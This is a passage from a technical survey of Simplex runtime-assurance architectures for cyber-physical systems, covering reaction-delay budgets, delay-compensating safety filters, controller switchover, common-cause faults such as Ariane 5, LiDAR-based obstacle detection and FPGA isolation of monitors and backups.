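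The limit can also be a deadline. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives a rover's switching rule from the region the rover could reach in one update period. The rule compares the longest completion time from any point in that region with the time left before the deadline.

SOTER's proof treats each computation as instantaneous and assumes that the backup runs on schedule. In 104 hours of simulated drone flight, the backup took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In all 34 crashes, the switching rule was right and the monitor had switched, but the operating system had not run the backup in time. If the 109 cases exclude the crashes, nearly one dangerous moment in four ended in a crash. The developers had used ordinary operating-system timers. They believe a real-time operating system,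 which schedules tasks by deadline or priority, would have prevented the crashes, but they did not test this.

### Filters that compensate for delay

A monitor can reduce the margin if it knows some of the commands that will act during the delay. The filter in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) cannot recall commands already on their way to the actuators, so it runs the plant model forward through these stored commands to predict the state in which a new command will take effect. It then applies the barrier condition to that state.

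In one simulation, a car doing 20 m/s followed another doing 14 m/s, and its actuators responded after 1.2 s. The car broke both the following-distance limit and the acceleration limit when its filter ignored the delay, but stayed within both when it used the predicting filter. When the predictor was set for a delay of only 0.6 s, the car broke the distance limit again. Adding a margin like the one Nanayakkara and colleagues proposed for estimation error restored safety. The method therefore still needs a bound on the error in the assumed delay.

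If the cart's whole 0.2 s delay lay between the command and the motor, and every stored command were "coast", prediction could move the trigger from 13.3 m to 12 m. Stored commands can't offset the wait for the next cycle, because the primary hasn't yet issued the commands that follow them.

Computing time varies, so it needs different treatment. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that starts a computation while there is still enough margin to cover a fixed delay. If the result arrives early, the filter stores it until the scheduled time, which keeps the delay constant provided that the solver always finishes by then. In a simulated spacecraft approach, the filter stayed safe with fewer optimiser calls than one that ran periodically with a margin for delay.

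Another option is to do without the solver. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, divide the state space into regions and derive a formula for the safe command in each, so the filter only has to detect when the plant enters a new region.

A common discrete-time condition requires the barrier function h at the next sample to be at least 1 − λ times its present value, where λ is between 0 and 1. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) builds on this condition. If a command takes an extra sample to act, it can no longer change the next value of h, so a filter has to predict further ahead.

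### Timing and collisions on real vehicles

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, tested a Simplex monitor on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The monitor ran under ordinary Linux on an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small embedded computer. Every 50 ms, it had 25 ms to compute a chain of boxes containing the positions the car could reach over the next second, and to check those boxes for collisions. It began with large time steps and halved them on each new pass, which made the boxes tighter. Before each pass, it estimated whether it had enough time left to complete that pass.

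At 1 m/s the computation took 9.4 ms on average. The longest computation in each one-minute run averaged 31.6 ms over 30 runs, and the spread between runs implies that at least one computation took more than 40 ms. The monitor missed its deadline in 0.03 per cent of checks, or about once every three minutes at 20 checks a second. With a 10 ms deadline it missed 1.6 per cent, or about once every three seconds. Musau and colleagues call these rates low, but whether they are low enough depends on what the system does after each miss.

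The timings also depended on the track. Each pass ended as soon as it found a possible collision, so runs with more unsafe verdicts generally had shorter computing times. The real track was slightly over 2 m across at its widest, and driving on it produced many unsafe verdicts. The same monitor might take longer on an open road, so engineers should include uneventful driving in their timing tests.

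In simulated races, each primary controller drove 60 one-minute runs without Simplex and 60 with it. The collision results are the number of runs with a collision in each set.

| Primary controller | Without Simplex | With Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 | 0 |
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 | 12 |
| Gap follower | 6 | 10 |

The paper's text reports fewer collisions for all three controllers, but its table shows an increase for the gap follower. With Simplex, the gap follower had ten collisions, all at 0.5 m/s in the lighter traffic, where it had none without Simplex. The backup, an unverified, slower gap follower limited to 0.3 m/s, controlled the car for most of that time. Driving that slowly among cars doing 0.5 m/s may itself have been hazardous.

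Missed deadlines probably explain few of the remaining collisions. The monitor checked that the car would not collide within a second if the current command stayed fixed, but it did not check other commands or whether the backup could still prevent a collision at the end of that second. In later experiments, extending the check further ahead eliminated the collisions, but the backup then drove far more of the time. The study shows that a small computer can run reachability checks at a useful rate, but not that the system met the condition for a safe delay.

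Computing may account for little of the total delay. On the delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues, the monitor needed about 4 ms at worst. In a simulation that used the same model as the proof, looking one 50 ms cycle ahead kept the robot within 1 m of its path. With the same lookahead, the real robot strayed between 5.4 and 11.4 m. Ten cycles were enough in a more realistic simulation but not in every test on the real robot, where only 15 cycles, or 0.75 s, kept it within the limit throughout.

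Jäger and colleagues say their model leaves out wheel slip, actuator latency and acceleration limits. They compensate for all three with a longer lookahead, but they found its length by trial, so it is not a proven bound. Including a measured actuator delay in the model would be easier to defend in a safety case.

### Switching to another computer

The backup may also have to take over because the primary's computer has failed. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance in Inherently Redundant Fail-Operational Systems* (Dörr, Sandmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype for a car with a separate controller for each of two wheel motors. If one controller fails, the other runs a reduced version of the failed controller's work. A small proxy circuit between each controller and its motor switches control, and the design triplicates this circuit so that a single hardware fault can't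 disable it.

The proxy regularly sends the controller a random number, which the controller must transform in a set way and return before a deadline. If the answer is late or wrong, the proxy cuts that controller off, activates the fallback on the other controller and sends it the last saved state. The prototype ran on a 4 ms cycle with 256 bits of state, and the proxy sent a random number every millisecond. Dörr and colleagues cut the power to one controller 300 times per setting. Detection took at most 1.380 ms, and activating the fallback and restoring its state took at most 3.187 ms. The total was therefore under 4.6 ms, well within the 50 to 100 ms for which the motors could tolerate a fault.

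Frequent challenges shorten detection but leave less room on the data bus for the state transfer. With 512 bits of state, the handover messages would no longer fit into one cycle. The measured time also ends when the state arrives, so it excludes the fallback's first command and the motor's response. These additional delays should fit easily into 50 ms. A larger gap is that the tests covered only complete failures. A controller that answers every challenge correctly but miscalculates its motor command would go undetected.

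*Sensor Data Transplantation for Redundant Hardware Switchover in Micro Autonomous Vehicles* (Lemieux-Mack, Leach and Angstadt, 2024) describes a small rover that switched control computers while driving. Each computer had its own sensors, and a circuit selected which computer's signals reached the motors. In 13 fault scenarios, including crashes, infinite loops and buffer overflows, the transfer took less than 10 ms with no visible change in speed or path. That time does not include detecting the fault.

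The transfer was this fast because the backup was already running with a working estimator. Starting the same autopilot software from scratch took 39 s on average with the rover standing still, and was impossible while it was moving. The researchers copied the estimator's state from the running computer to the restarting one. This cut the average to between 21 and 23 s with the rover standing still. It also made starting possible while the rover was moving, in a median of 25 to 30 s. The average while moving was higher, at 43 to 47 s, because the estimator sometimes reset itself. If a backup starts only when it is needed, or a design reboots its only computer, the reaction delay has to include the full startup time.

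### Handover transients and the backup's memory

Hobbs and colleagues point out that Simplex switches to the backup rather than bringing it in gradually, so the command can jump. The cart's command jumps from accelerating at 3 m/s² to braking at 5 m/s², which could make the wheels slip or shift a load. A designer can ramp the command instead, but the time the ramp takes then counts towards the reaction delay.

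A backup with memory can also take over with the wrong stored values. Many controllers contain an integrator, a running total of past error that compensates for steady disturbances such as wind or extra weight. Suppose a drone carries a payload that adds 10 per cent to its weight. If the backup's integrator starts at zero, the backup commands only enough thrust to hold up the unloaded drone, which begins to fall with an acceleration of about 0.9 m/s². Leaving the integrator running while the backup is idle can be worse, because the backup's commands don't reach the motors and so can't remove the error. The total keeps growing, and at handover the backup may command full thrust.

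The usual remedy, called bumpless transfer, keeps adjusting the idle integrator so that the backup's output matches the command in use. In a Simplex system, that command comes from a controller that may be failing, so it is safer to match a slow average of earlier commands and to limit the values the integrator can take. Saved state needs the same caution, because the fallback in the wheel-motor prototype, for example, starts from the last values the failed controller wrote, which would be a problem if that controller had written nonsense before it stopped.

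The proof also has to account for the backup controller's internal state. The law u = Kx has no internal state, so its recoverable set contains only plant states x. If the backup has internal state z, the recoverable set consists of pairs (x, z), and the monitor has to check both. For example, a drone at a given height and speed may be recoverable if the backup's integrator is properly initialised, but not if the integrator starts at zero.

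Switching between two backups carries a similar risk. With a ten-cycle lookahead, the delivery robot broke its limit after switching directly to a second backup during a recovery, even though Jäger and colleagues had verified both backups.

### When the monitor misses its own deadline

The switch should pass the primary's command only with a fresh approval from the monitor, and otherwise pass the backup's command. If the monitor hasn't finished in time, the switch should not reuse the last approval, because it applies to an earlier state. A hung monitor can't enforce this rule, so the timer that enforces it has to run in the switch or in separate hardware. For the cart, the timer can expire 60 ms after the start of the last approved cycle, since the budget already allows 50 ms for waiting and 10 ms for computing. Each approval also needs a sequence number so that the switch can reject a delayed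 copy of an old one.

Switching on every missed deadline may reduce availability too much. With a miss every three seconds, the backup would hardly ever hand back control. The designer can tolerate one miss before switching, but must then add another cycle to T. For the cart at 10 m/s, an extra 50 ms moves the trigger out by about 0.85 m. It is risky to assume that two misses in a row are very unlikely, because an overloaded processor tends to miss several deadlines together.

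A monitor can also have a usable answer ready before time runs out. Each completed pass of the racing car's algorithm gives boxes that contain every path in its model, so a "safe" verdict from an early, coarse pass remains valid. When a timer expires, the monitor could stop the current pass and use the result of the last completed one. Musau and colleagues let the pass finish instead, which caused the overruns. If the first pass hasn't finished when the timer expires, the backup should take over.

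The system can also store a recovery path in advance. Hobbs and colleagues note that a system that keeps checking recovery paths can revert to the last safe one at any time. This works only if the plant is still where that path assumes, so the check has to allow for the delay before the path starts.

The crashes in the SOTER experiments show that the backup needs a deadline too. If the backup computes its command first in every cycle, as in the design by Abdi and colleagues, the system can raise an alarm when that command is missing, while the primary is still working and the plant has room to stop.

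### What to log

A time margin can shrink for months without causing a failure. A software update may add a millisecond, a hot processor may slow down, and worn brakes may take longer to build up force. To catch this, the system should log when the sensor took each reading, when the monitor started and finished, when the switch acted, and when the backup's command reached the actuator. The timestamps have to come from one clock or from synchronised clocks.

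The most useful number to log is the smallest slack in each hour, which is the time left before the deadline in the slowest cycle. If the monitor has 10 ms to finish and its slowest cycle goes from 4 ms to 7 ms after an update, the slack has halved, even if the average hasn't changed. The log should also record missed deadlines, the longest run of consecutive misses and the age of the oldest reading used in a decision. It should include the processor load and software version so that engineers can trace a change to its cause.

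The log should record the time from each braking command to the first measured deceleration, and the time until braking reaches full strength, because software timestamps can't show when the brakes take effect. Engineers can measure both during ordinary stops if the primary uses the same brakes. When any measured part of the delay exceeds its allowance, they should recalculate T and move the trigger before the machine runs again, even if the other parts are under theirs.

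## Finding faults that the primary and backup controllers share

A backup that gets control in time can still fail if the same fault disabled both controllers. Engineers call this a common-cause fault, a term that also covers a fault that disables the monitor together with whatever it monitors. A Simplex system has some protection because its backup is a different and simpler program. But the two controllers usually share the actuators, and often the sensors, the processor and assumptions about how the machine behaves.

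Faults that the primary and backup controllers share are hard to catch once the machine is running, so the designer has to find them beforehand. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) considers a self-driving car with a main driving system and a simpler supervisor that can take over. The paper lists which of the two should detect each kind of fault on the road. It assigns common-cause faults to neither and relies on good design practice instead.

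### Tracing what each part depends on

The designer first lists everything that the primary, the monitor and the backup each need, then everything those items need, and so on down to the power supply and the written specification. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of failures in computer-controlled machines, sorts faults into six layers: physical process, sensors, estimator, controller, firmware and network. These layers make a good first checklist, to which the designer should add power, clocks, software libraries, the plant model, the specification and the actuators.

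Block diagrams tend to leave out what the blocks share, so it is better to work from the wiring plan, the list of libraries linked into each program, and a record of where each constant came from. The table covers a simple version of the cart and leaves out items that only one part uses, such as the primary's camera.

| Item | Primary | Monitor | Backup | Example of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
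| Range sensor | × | × | | It freezes, so the primary drives on and the monitor finds no danger |
| Estimator | × | × | | One invalid number crashes it |
| Processor, clock and operating system | × | × | × | A crash stops all three programs |
| Power supply | × | × | × | A dip in voltage resets the computer |
| Data bus | × | | × | The primary floods it, and the braking command has to wait |
| Brakes | × | | × | Worn pads weaken every stop |
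| Plant model | × | × | × | The load is heavier than the model assumes |
| Specification | × | × | × | It leaves out ramps, where gravity weakens the braking |

An item with two or three marks isn't necessarily a defect. If springs apply the cart's brakes and electricity holds them off, a total power failure stops the cart, so sharing the power supply does little harm. The same failure would crash a drone. For each marked item, the designer has to work out what every part that uses it would do if the item stopped working, and if it kept working but gave wrong results. Separate processors remove some of the marks, but none in the last three rows.

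### A correct backup with weak brakes

Suppose wear has reduced the cart's braking from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s². At 10 m/s it now needs 12.5 m to stop. A backup designed for a 10 m stopping distance brakes as intended, but the cart still hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. The 13.3 m trigger distance calculated for a 0.2 s reaction delay doesn't prevent the collision. In the worst case, the delay uses up the extra distance, and the cart hits the wall at about 4.7 m/s.

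The primary controller makes its ordinary stops with the same brakes that the backup uses for a rescue, so when the brakes are worn, both slow the vehicle less than intended, even though all the software is correct. The wear therefore makes a rescue more likely to be needed and less likely to work.

One remedy is a second brake that the primary never uses. Another is to measure the deceleration in every ordinary stop and give the monitor the latest figure minus a margin. With 4 m/s² in the formula, the trigger distance increases to 16.1 m. Törngren and colleagues make the main driving system responsible for detecting faults in the brakes and steering, although these also report their status to the supervisor. In a Simplex system, a verified component should measure the deceleration, because otherwise the backup's proof depends on the unverified primary to detect weak brakes.

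The plant model can go out of date even when no part has worn. Bulusu gives the example of a drone whose payload changes while its firmware keeps the old controller gains, which can make the drone unstable. If the engineers derived both controllers from the same figure for the drone's mass, the payload change invalidates both controllers.

### What a small overlap costs

The beta-factor model gives a rough estimate of how much a shared fault matters. It assumes that two channels each fail with probability p, that a fraction β of those failures hits both channels, and that the rest are independent. The probability that both channels fail is then βp + (1 − β)²p².

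If each channel has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of failing, and the channels are fully independent, they fail together 1 time in 100 million. If a fraction β of 5 per cent of failures are shared, they fail together about 1 time in 200,000, which is 500 times as often. Shared failures make up more than 99 per cent of these joint failures. Making each channel twice as reliable would therefore only halve the risk of a joint failure, whereas with independent channels it would cut the risk to a quarter. β would have to be about as small as p, or 0.01 per cent, for shared failures to cause no more joint failures than independent ones do.

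The two channels of a Simplex system are not equally reliable, so the model needs adapting. Suppose that in some period the backup has to take over from the primary with probability 1 in 100, the backup is unable to work with probability 1 in 100,000, and 5 per cent of the backup's failures also disable the primary. Both then fail together about 6 times in 10 million, compared with once in 10 million if their failures were independent. However many failures they share, they can't fail together more often than the backup fails. But relying on that limit requires an accurate estimate of how often the backup fails, including in the unusual states in which switches happen.

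The 5 per cent is an assumption, and testing can't replace it with a measurement when the probabilities are this small. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two channels fail together at most once in 100 million hours, a team would need about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, of operation without a joint failure. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, similarly concludes that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at very high levels of reliability. The model is mainly useful for showing that removing a shared item usually helps more than improving either channel.

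### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The rocket had two inertial reference units to measure its attitude and movement, one active and the other running as a standby. According to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software.

The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One of its functions aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for a while so that a late hold in the countdown would not force a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the project kept it to keep the software common to both rockets.

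During the flight, this function tried to convert a 64-bit number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was too large, so the unit's computer shut down. The standby unit had shut down for the same reason one data cycle (72 ms) earlier, so the main computer had nothing to switch to. It then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection.

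Engineers had looked for such overflows and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, and believed that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data. The full flight simulations used software models instead of the real units. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight signals would have exposed the fault.

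The shutdown followed the specification, which required the processor to stop after any exception. That makes sense for a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably healthy. But a software error triggered by a particular input stops every copy that receives that input. The Inquiry Board traced the requirement to a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures".

A Simplex backup differs from the primary, so its control law is unlikely to contain the same faulty line. But a simpler backup flight program on Ariane would have failed too if it had read the same two inertial units. A bug in any driver, message parser or maths library that both paths use can also affect both controllers, however different they are. A specification that omits the real operating conditions can mislead the people who write both controllers.

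The Board wanted every critical device to come with a statement of its operating limits. For a backup, this statement should give the range of each input over which engineers verified the backup. The designer should compare those ranges with everything a faulty primary could make the machine do, which may go well beyond normal operation.

*The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, a summary from the European Space Agency, includes a rule that no sensor may stop sending its best available data. In a Simplex system, such data also need a warning flag and a wider error bound, or the monitor would treat a rough estimate as a normal measurement.

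### Independently written programs fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately to avoid copied errors, and the machine acts on the majority result. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile, and had to pass 200 random acceptance tests.

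The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed. At the reported failure rates, the chance of eight independent programs failing together even once in the million tests would have been less than one in a billion.

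Programs can fail together in this way even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, and that each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 1 input in 10,000. If the programs fail independently of each other on hard inputs, both fail on 1 hard input in 100, or 1 input in 100,000 overall. That is 1,000 times as often as if their failures were independent across all inputs. Knight and Leveson's programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been difficult.

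This result doesn't apply directly to a Simplex backup, which solves an easier problem than the primary. A cluttered scene can cause errors in a neural network but doesn't affect a program that only applies the brakes. The safety argument requires the backup to work from every recoverable state, whatever the primary has done, so the two controllers don't have to fail independently. A proof can establish that the control law meets this requirement. The overlap in their failures is then limited to what the proof assumes, such as the grip of the tyres, which an icy floor reduces for both controllers.

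The cost of writing extra versions used to discourage N-version programming. Shape of Code's 2026 software-engineering blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* reports that people are trying it again because language models have made those versions cheap. If the same model writes both the primary and backup controllers, it belongs on the list of shared items, because both controllers may contain the same misreading of the specification.

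### A separate detector for missed obstacles

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes four fatal crashes of cars under automated control in which the system failed to detect something in its path or ignored it. The paper's design adds a safety layer with its own obstacle detector. If this detector finds an obstacle that the primary missed and the car could hit, the safety layer brakes.

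The detector uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with a rotating stack of laser beams, and simple geometry instead of a neural network. In each vertical column of points, it starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes has hit the ground. It then calculates the slope from each point to the next. The slope is near zero on flat ground and near 90 degrees on an upright surface. A change in slope of more than 10 degrees marks the start of an obstacle, which the detector doesn't have to identify.

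This makes it possible to prove which obstacles the detector will find. It always detects an obstacle that two beams hit, but detects one hit by a single beam only if the slope from the last ground point is steep enough. Two beams 0.3 degrees apart are about 10 cm apart in height at a distance of 20 m, but 39 cm apart at 75 m. The minimum height that guarantees detection therefore grows with distance, and Bansal and colleagues bound it with a straight line, y ≥ kx + b, where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the sensor.

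The guarantee holds only if the beams return, which fog, dust or a very absorbent surface can prevent. The paper's rule of thumb is that haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The obstacle must also be wide enough to catch a beam, about 18 cm at 75 m for the sensor in one of the paper's tests. At least one beam must also hit the ground in front of the obstacle, so very close objects need another sensor.

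The distance at which detection is certain limits the car's safe speed. If the car can decelerate at a, its reaction delay is L and the available stopping distance is D, the highest safe speed is √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL. The paper puts the final aL under the root sign, which makes the limit too high. With a = 7.5 m/s², D = 21 m and L = 0.2 s, the printed formula gives 17.8 m/s instead of 16.3 m/s.

The simulations used a delay of 0.01 s, which gave a limit of 17.71 m/s for an obstacle 0.75 m high. The measured delays were longer. The safety layer took up to 38 ms for detection and up to 10 ms for fault handling, not counting the wait for sensor data or the time the brakes need to build up force. The 2,400 simulations covered different speeds and distances, and some had the primary's detections removed. Below the limit, when the primary missed obstacles, the outcomes matched those of a car that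 braked from the start. The speeds tested below the limit were 5, 10 and 15 m/s, so the optimistic delay probably doesn't undermine the result.

They also ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. An automatic comparison found detections matching 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 of the mismatches to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split in two, leaving no missed obstacles. Many of the labels mark the same object in successive frames, so the sample contains fewer than 7,565 distinct obstacles.

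The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. Later steps group the points and filter out false alarms, and this filtering could in principle discard a real obstacle. The collision guarantee also applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away. Once the primary reports an obstacle, the safety layer stops intervening, even if the primary then steers into the obstacle. A blinded LiDAR would disable the safety layer's detector along with any part of the primary that relies on the same sensor. Törngren and colleagues recommend giving the supervisor its own sensors for this reason.

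### When the safety layer may use the primary's outputs

Perception Simplex can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may brake for a car parked in the next lane. The primary controller can usually locate the lanes, but it does so with a neural network that nobody has verified. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) examines when the safety layer can use such an output without inheriting its faults.

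They draw the software as a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means that a fault can spread that way. The graph has no loops. The primary's obstacle detector, which the safety layer checks, is the reference point, and the answer depends on where the borrowed function lies:

- **Upstream functions** feed the primary's obstacle detector. An example is a program that cleans up the sensor data first. If the safety layer uses its output too, one fault can blind both detectors. The paper proves that this breaks the original guarantee and forbids it.
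- **Independent functions** have no path to or from the obstacle detector. The paper treats lane detection as one. If the lanes are correct, a missed obstacle still can't get past the safety layer, so the guarantee survives.
- **Downstream functions** use the obstacle detector's output, as a route planner does. Feeding their output back to the safety layer would create a loop, which the analysis doesn't cover, so the paper excludes them without proving that they are unsafe.

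Using lane detection in the safety layer adds risk, as the probabilities in the paper show. The argument for using it is that a car with wrong lane data is already in danger, much as a car without brakes is, and Perception Simplex does not guarantee safety in either case. To see the added risk, suppose both lane detection and the primary's obstacle detection are faulty. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault causes unsafe driving by itself, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing stops it, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. Perception Simplex then fails with probability f₁, and Synergistic Simplex with probability f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃.

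With invented values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, the risk rises from 20 to 52 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the primary alone. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal, which is true only if f₂f₃ is small.

The paper's definition of independence also has a gap, because it rules out a path between the two functions but allows them to share a source. In the paper's main test, one neural network produced both the lanes and the obstacle detections from the same camera and LiDAR data. A fault in a shared part of that network could both hide an obstacle and misplace the lane boundary, then reach the safety layer through the lane data. The same danger is the reason for the paper's rule against upstream functions. A designer should therefore also check that the borrowed function and the function being checked share no unverified source.

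The risk also depends on whether the safety layer uses the output to brake less or to brake more. Synergistic Simplex uses lane data to brake less, so an error in that data can cause a collision. If the safety layer used an output only to brake more, an error would cause unnecessary stops, which are a much smaller problem for the cart.

When the primary proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer can also report which constraint the action violates and request another action. It checks the new proposal too, and brakes if it fails the check. Because no unchecked action is carried out, the primary can't weaken the guarantee through this link. The proof doesn't account for time, however, so the wait for a second proposal has to fit within the reaction delay.

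The driving simulator tests of the lane link included ten runs for each design and scenario. In every run, the primary controller failed to detect a parked obstacle, which was either in the car's own lane or in the next one.

| Design | Own lane: runs with a collision | Next lane: routes completed | Next lane: average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.53 s |
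| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.30 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.14 s |

The gain in availability is large, but the tests assumed that lane detection was always correct, so they don't measure the risk that the link adds. In a different simulator, the researchers tested the link that sends constraints to the primary. The car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane, in cases where the planner started changing lanes before the car reached the braking zone.

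### Delaying the backup's input

Some shared inputs can't be removed. If both controllers need the same message and a malformed one crashes any program that reads it, the backup can survive by reading it later than the primary. *A physics-based strategy for cyber resilience of CPS* (Mertoguno, Craven and colleagues, 2019) presents such a design, BFT++, mainly as a defence against malicious inputs. The design relies on a heavy machine hardly moving during a few control cycles.

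A short queue delays the backup's inputs by one or more control cycles. If the primary misses its output at the end of a cycle, the system assumes it has crashed and empties the queue, discarding the message that caused the crash before the backup can read it. Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues (2024), in *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, give the timing condition T_crash ≤ D·T_sc ≤ T_d − T_r. Here T_crash is the time from the bad input to the crash, D is the number of slots in the queue, T_sc is the length of a control cycle, T_d is the longest loss of control the plant can tolerate, and T_r is the time needed to recover.

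Suppose a bad message crashes the primary within 40 ms, the cycle lasts 50 ms and recovery takes 30 ms. A one-slot queue satisfies the condition if the plant can tolerate 80 ms without control. But the queue releases the message at the end of the cycle, which is also the earliest the system notices the crash. A second slot would be safer but would require the plant to tolerate 130 ms without control.

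The effect of old inputs depends on the backup. The cart's backup applies full braking whatever the sensors read, so old inputs don't weaken it. A feedback backup, however, responds to an earlier state of the plant. In the two-variable example by Hobbs and colleagues, the backup becomes unstable once its input is more than about 0.7 s old, and its recoverable set shrinks at much shorter delays. The designer has to recalculate that set with the delay included, and also allow for the readings lost when the system empties the queue.

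The same message could also crash the monitor. Delaying the monitor's input by one cycle would protect it but add that cycle to the reaction delay. Alternatively, the monitor can read live data, and the switch's timer can bring in the backup if the monitor stops.

A queue works only if a few isolated inputs cause the fault and its effects appear quickly. A message that slowly corrupts memory will reach the backup before the primary crashes. A delayed backup wouldn't have saved Ariane 5 either, because the rocket was still accelerating, so the next reading after the queue was emptied would also have been too large.

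## Running the monitor and backup on isolated hardware

Many early Simplex systems ran the primary, monitor and backup as separate tasks on one processor, under one operating system. They could therefore tolerate an error in the primary's logic, such as a wrong sign in its control law, but not a fault in the software or hardware that all three shared.

Suppose the cart's camera driver has a bug. The driver runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where code can write to all of the computer's memory. It writes to the wrong address, the kernel crashes, and no task runs again. The backup-first order used by Abdi and colleagues leaves a safe command in the actuator buffer, but nothing updates that command after the crash. The cart can keep braking, but a drone needs new motor commands because one that was right 50 ms ago soon becomes wrong. Bak and colleagues wanted the backup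 to survive such crashes and also faults in the processor and in the middleware, the software that passes data between programs.

### Moving the monitor and backup into an FPGA

The System-Level Simplex design keeps the primary on an ordinary processor and builds the safety-critical parts as circuits in an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. The backup's control law becomes a circuit, so it doesn't need an operating system.

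The wiring matters as much as the chip. The sensors and actuators connect to the FPGA, and the processor can reach them only through it. One control cycle then has five steps:

1. The FPGA samples the sensors and copies the readings to a place where the processor can read them.
2. The primary reads them, computes a command and sends it to the FPGA.
3. Meanwhile, the backup circuit computes its own command from the same readings.
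4. The monitor circuit tests the state and selects one of the two commands.
5. The FPGA sends the selected command to the actuators.

If the operating system crashes during step 2, the FPGA still carries out the other steps. The primary's commands, like the monitor's approvals, need sequence numbers so that the monitor can reject old commands.

The circuits run in parallel, so the primary can't take processing time from the monitor. For a plant with four state variables, computing x'Px takes 20 multiplications. A circuit that does one multiplication per tick of a 100 MHz clock needs about 0.2 µs in every cycle, so the designer can calculate the worst case from the circuit instead of looking for it in timing logs.

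To save space, circuit designers often store each value in a fixed number of bits, and a result that is too large can wrap round to a small one. If x'Px wraps round, the monitor may get a small value just when the plant is far outside the recoverable set. Arithmetic that holds such results at the largest representable value prevents this. An FPGA design can contain mistakes just as a program can, so a safety case has to examine it as thoroughly as safety-critical software.

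### From a checked model to a working circuit

Engineers describe FPGA circuits in a language such as VHDL, and a description written by hand can differ from the design they verified. Bak and colleagues instead use tools that build a model of the system in AADL, a language for describing an embedded system's parts and their connections. The tools check this model and generate the VHDL from it. Checking the model can catch, for example, a connection that lets the primary bypass the switch and reach an actuator.

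The monitor's logic also needs checking. Bak (2009), in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, describes an industrial case study that used model checking, which examines every state a model can reach, to help create and verify this logic, and then generated VHDL from it. Such a result still depends on an accurate plant model and on the tools that turn VHDL into a chip configuration, because the proof does not cover errors those tools introduce.

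Bak and colleagues tested System-Level Simplex on an inverted pendulum, which falls quickly if control stops. The system withstood the faults they injected into the control software and the operating system. The design should also survive a failed processor because the monitor and backup run on separate hardware, but the reported tests covered only software faults.

They also designed a pacemaker and compared its safety guarantees with those of a previous-generation model. A pacemaker suits Simplex because its essential job, keeping the heart from going too long without a beat, is simple. Extra features, such as adjusting the rate during exercise, are harder to verify. The comparison of guarantees isn't evidence of better results in patients.

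### Why cores on one chip are not independent computers

Giving the monitor its own core on a multicore chip does not fully isolate it, because the cores still compete for main memory and usually for a cache (a small, fast memory). Bak (2013), in *Verifiable COTS-based cyber-physical systems*, calls unpredictable interference in shared memory the primary problem with using off-the-shelf parts in real-time systems.

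Suppose the monitor's check takes 0.1 ms when its data are in the cache. The primary then loads a large neural network, which pushes the monitor's data out. The monitor must now fetch 2,000 items from main memory at 0.1 µs each, which adds 0.2 ms. If the other three cores are using memory constantly, each fetch may have to wait for three others, which raises the added time to 0.8 ms. The check then takes 0.9 ms, nine times as long as before, with no change to the monitor's code.

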